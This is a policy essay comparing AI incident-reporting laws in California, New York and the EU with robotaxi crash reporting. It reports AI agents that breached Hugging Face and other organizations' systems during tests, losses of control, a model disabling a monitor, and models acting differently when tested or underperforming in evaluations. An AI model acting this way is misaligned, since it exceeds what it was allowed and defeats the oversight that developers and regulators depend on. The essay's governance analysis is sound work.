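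The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 of the Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires their developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

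In the table, a model's "weights" are the numbers set during its training. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
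| Trigger | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
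| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
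| Required content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Same | Under the code, dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its role, and the company's response; later, a root cause analysis and related patterns |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | Under the code, every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |
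| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws set a very high bar for property damage. A robotaxi company must report any crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage, but SB 53 appears to require a report on property damage alone only if it exceeds $1 billion. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody dies or gets hurt. The deception trigger, however, requires no harm at all, and NHTSA's crash order has no equivalent.

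The American forms also require little detail. NHTSA's crash form requires post-crash details, but SB 53 requires "a short and plain statement", which a company could provide in two sentences without mentioning what its model did after staff first tried to stop it. The law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but many incidents are much less serious than a catastrophe.

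Unlike the federal crash order, the EU's code requires signatories to investigate the causes of an incident and to look for incidents in police reports, the news, social media and incident databases.

### Agents that entered other companies' systems

An incident in July 2026 showed how much these definitions matter. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agent was responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

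OpenAI revealed on July 21 that two of its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). On August 26, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report and a link to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator.

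Other AI companies then disclosed their own incidents (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed four between July 30 and September 9, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Similarly, a news report from Atlanta led the school district in Austin to search its bus footage. One disclosure may prompt others, though some of the AI companies may already have been investigating.

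*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI itself told European regulators about the Hugging Face incident. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may have believed it did not have to file a report.

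In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

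California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued the company on November 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

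### Whether a failed test counts

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the attack caused no reported deaths or injuries and its immediate consequences were limited. The law's deception trigger might apply if the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, but the company could argue that the incident did not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force. Bonta's lawsuit relies on a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

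Under the EU's code, a developer must report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required a report on this incident but may not require one on a similar incident in future. The uncertainty comes from the Act's exemption for models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping" before putting them on the market, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes. If every agent in the July test had been an unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

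A good argument also supports the opposite reading. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an introductory passage of the Act, says developers should report a serious incident caused by a model's "development or use". The code covers "the entire model lifecycle". But a recital helps interpret the law and doesn't create duties by itself, and a voluntary code cannot extend the law to models that the Act excludes. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiry raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

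Robotaxi rules offer a simple way to decide which failures must be reported. NHTSA's order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads, whatever the car's commercial status. A company doesn't have to report a prototype that hits a wall on a private test track, but it must report one that breaks through the fence and hits a parked car on the street. A similar rule for AI models would exempt failures that stay inside the developer's own test systems and require a report as soon as an agent enters someone else's computer.

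### No bystanders, mileage or permit

A robotaxi carries its owner's name and a number plate, so a firefighter who has never seen its software can report it to the right company. Hugging Face could see that an agent was attacking it but could not tell whose it was. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public statement and OpenAI's. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigators might have needed much longer to trace the attack.

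Hugging Face had a reason to look, but when a model disables a monitor inside its developer's own test system, only employees see it. OpenAI had published 27 incidents but reportedly acknowledged 80, which suggests how many can stay unknown outside a company. To check a developer's test records, regulators have no independent source like the city logs and school bus cameras that helped expose missing robotaxi incidents.

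Protecting employees who report failures therefore matters more for other AI systems than for robotaxis. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. But its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Cruise, a contractor and remote assistance staff in Arizona had some of the earliest evidence of the dragging. People in similar jobs at an AI company might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

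AI developers also have no obvious equivalent of miles driven. Eighty losses of control would be 0.8 per thousand test runs if there were 100,000 runs, but 0.008 per thousand if there were 10 million. Even if OpenAI published the number of runs, they might not be comparable. One run might last a minute and another several days, and a test of hacking ability gives an agent more opportunity to do damage than a test of spelling. Developers would also have to agree on how to count incidents. If 50 copies of one agent make the same mistake, a company could count one incident or 50. The EU's code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report, which saves paperwork but makes a simple count of reports misleading.

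The lack of a permit also changes a developer's incentives to report. In the earlier calculation for Cruise, the possible loss of its permit mattered far more than the fines. Suppose a model developer could save $5 million by hiding an incident and has a 10% chance of being discovered. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $100,000 to its expected loss. If the company has a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, which would add $60 million.

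The EU's maximum fines are therefore large enough to influence such a decision, but the Commission could impose much less, and it can fine a company for failing to report only if the Act covers the incident. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lets the Commission fine a company that sends "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request, a rule that would fit a case like Cruise's.

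In the United States, New York comes closest to requiring a permit. From 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop or run a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. But the statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the law does not require the office to judge whether the model is safe.

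California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after the first November incident it cited. Bonta's lawsuit also seeks to change how OpenAI operates, but it came 118 days after the company's disclosure, and a court still has to decide it. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, but that would not necessarily stop a company from testing an unreleased model on its own computers.

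### Secrecy that is easier to justify

AI developers have a better case for hiding incident narratives than Tesla had for hiding its crash narratives. Tesla could not plausibly argue that a reader would use them to cause another crash, but a detailed account of how an AI agent got into another company's systems could help criminals do the same at other companies, which may still have the same weakness. The California legislature gave this kind of danger as its reason for keeping incident reports out of public records.

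A complete exemption still hides more than necessary. A developer could publish when an incident began, who noticed it, how long the model ran before anyone stopped it, and whether staff had seen similar behaviour before. These details would help other developers check their own monitoring without helping an attacker.

California's yearly summaries will be a poor substitute for the incident reports themselves, because the state must remove company names and combine the incidents. The high reporting threshold may also leave it with few incidents to combine. SB 53 has a better rule for developers that redact the safety documents they publish, who must describe what they removed and justify the redaction as far as they safely can. The same rule would work for incident reports.

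### What researchers have taken from transport

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 cites in its findings, draws ideas about reporting from transport. It describes NASA's system for confidential reports from pilots and mentions the systems run by the NTSB and NHTSA. California then created a way to submit reports but no team of investigators like the NTSB's.

That omission may matter more than the deadlines. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts aviation, where specialists investigate accidents in depth, with public databases of AI failures, which have no such investigators. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, includes patrol robots that warded off homeless people and a chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Such a collection can alert developers to problems they had not considered, but finding a common technical cause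 in such different events is hard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and it treats the scope of mandatory reporting as unresolved.

Investigators would need the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system it ran on, and information about the software tools it could use. California's robotaxi recorders must cover at least 30 seconds before a collision, but such a short window would not work for an agent, which may run for three days and take the step that leads to the incident on the first. The EU's code asks companies to keep records beforehand, because they may lose or overwrite relevant information before they notice an incident. They must retain incident documentation for at least five years.

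Some researchers want to go further and copy aviation's protection for people who report. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to separate incident reporting from liability under the AI Act and to create independent investigators. The EU's code takes only a small step towards this by recognizing that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Full protection would have the same drawback for AI developers as for robotaxi companies, because a faulty model, like a fleet's software, has many copies. The case for independent investigators is stronger, since they could obtain and examine the logs without limiting a regulator's power to intervene. *Beyond Training* cautions that aviation, finance and medicine provide only partial lessons.

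*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists five criteria for judging governments: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses or other warning signs, arrangements for sharing information, and published records of how they handled specific incidents. NHTSA's crash reporting would meet all of them except the one on near misses. SB 53 has a channel, a duty and rules for sharing, and its deception trigger covers one important warning sign. Its planned summaries may not meet the last criterion, because they will combine incidents instead of describing each one.

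### How much of the robotaxi model to copy

California's DMV can ask a robotaxi company about every incident of the same type. The case for copying this power is that regulators in both industries depend on logs that only the company holds. SB 53 does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services that power, and Attorney General Rob Bonta had to use subpoenas.

Frontier developers are also easier to supervise in that there are few of them. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety code expected its rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. NHTSA's crash order applies to 106 companies. A small office could read every report from a dozen developers and follow up by phone.

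The strongest argument against copying robotaxi reporting concerns failure counts. Nobody wants a robotaxi to crash, but AI developers run tests to make their models fail. If regulators ranked companies by their number of losses of control, a company that tested carefully could look worse than one that barely tested. Robotaxi companies with better sensors can look worse for a similar reason, because they detect more collisions, but at least everyone can agree on what a collision is. Two AI companies might use "loss of control" for very different events.

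The number of recorded incidents could even fall while the danger grows. Unlike a robotaxi, which does not conceal its collisions, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The EU's code includes this in its definition of deception, along with deliberately performing worse during an evaluation. If a developer's new model produces half as many recorded incidents as the old one, it may be safer or better at avoiding detection.

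Regulators would do better to copy the robotaxi reporting process than its statistics. They could require a report within five days whenever an AI agent enters an outside system without permission, even if the model is unreleased and nobody is hurt. Less serious losses of control could go into a periodic report, as minor robotaxi crashes do. Large developers will often already file a report that could include them, because SB 53 requires them to send California summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York might be able to add such requirements without passing another law, since the RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting rules.
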